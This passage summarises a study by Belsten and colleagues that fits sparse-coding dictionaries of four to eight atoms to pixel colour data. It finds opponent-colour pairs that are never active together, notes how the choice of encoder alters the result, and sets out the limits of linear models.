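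They then fitted dictionaries with four to eight atoms. With four, the atoms for black and white leaned towards blue, because no other atom covered that region. With five, the dictionary had three hues separate from black and white, and with six, it had the four pure hues plus black and white. With seven, black split into brown and a dark bluish purple, and with eight, black reappeared alongside a new violet. Most of the atoms from the six-atom dictionary remained. That dictionary had lower error and a smaller sum of coefficients than two other sets of six colours, and rotating its hues made the objective worse.

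Sparse coding never used the red and green atoms together for one colour, even though they do not point in exactly opposite directions. The same held for blue with yellow and black with white. This resembles colour perception, although nobody had built it in. When the researchers replaced the search for the best code with inner products and a ReLU, the red and green atoms were both active for some colours. The choice of encoder can therefore change what a dictionary appears to show.

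These data suit a linear model because each data point is a single pixel, so the model does not have to represent how surfaces occlude one another, and dividing by each image's average had removed much of the effect of lighting. Even so, the mutually exclusive pairs violate the model's assumption of independent coefficients, and Belsten and colleagues suggest building the exclusion into the model. Researchers also dispute the status of the four hues, and searches for cells tuned to them have been largely inconclusive. Belsten and colleagues expect that separating colour from shape will require multistage models, not linear ones like theirs.
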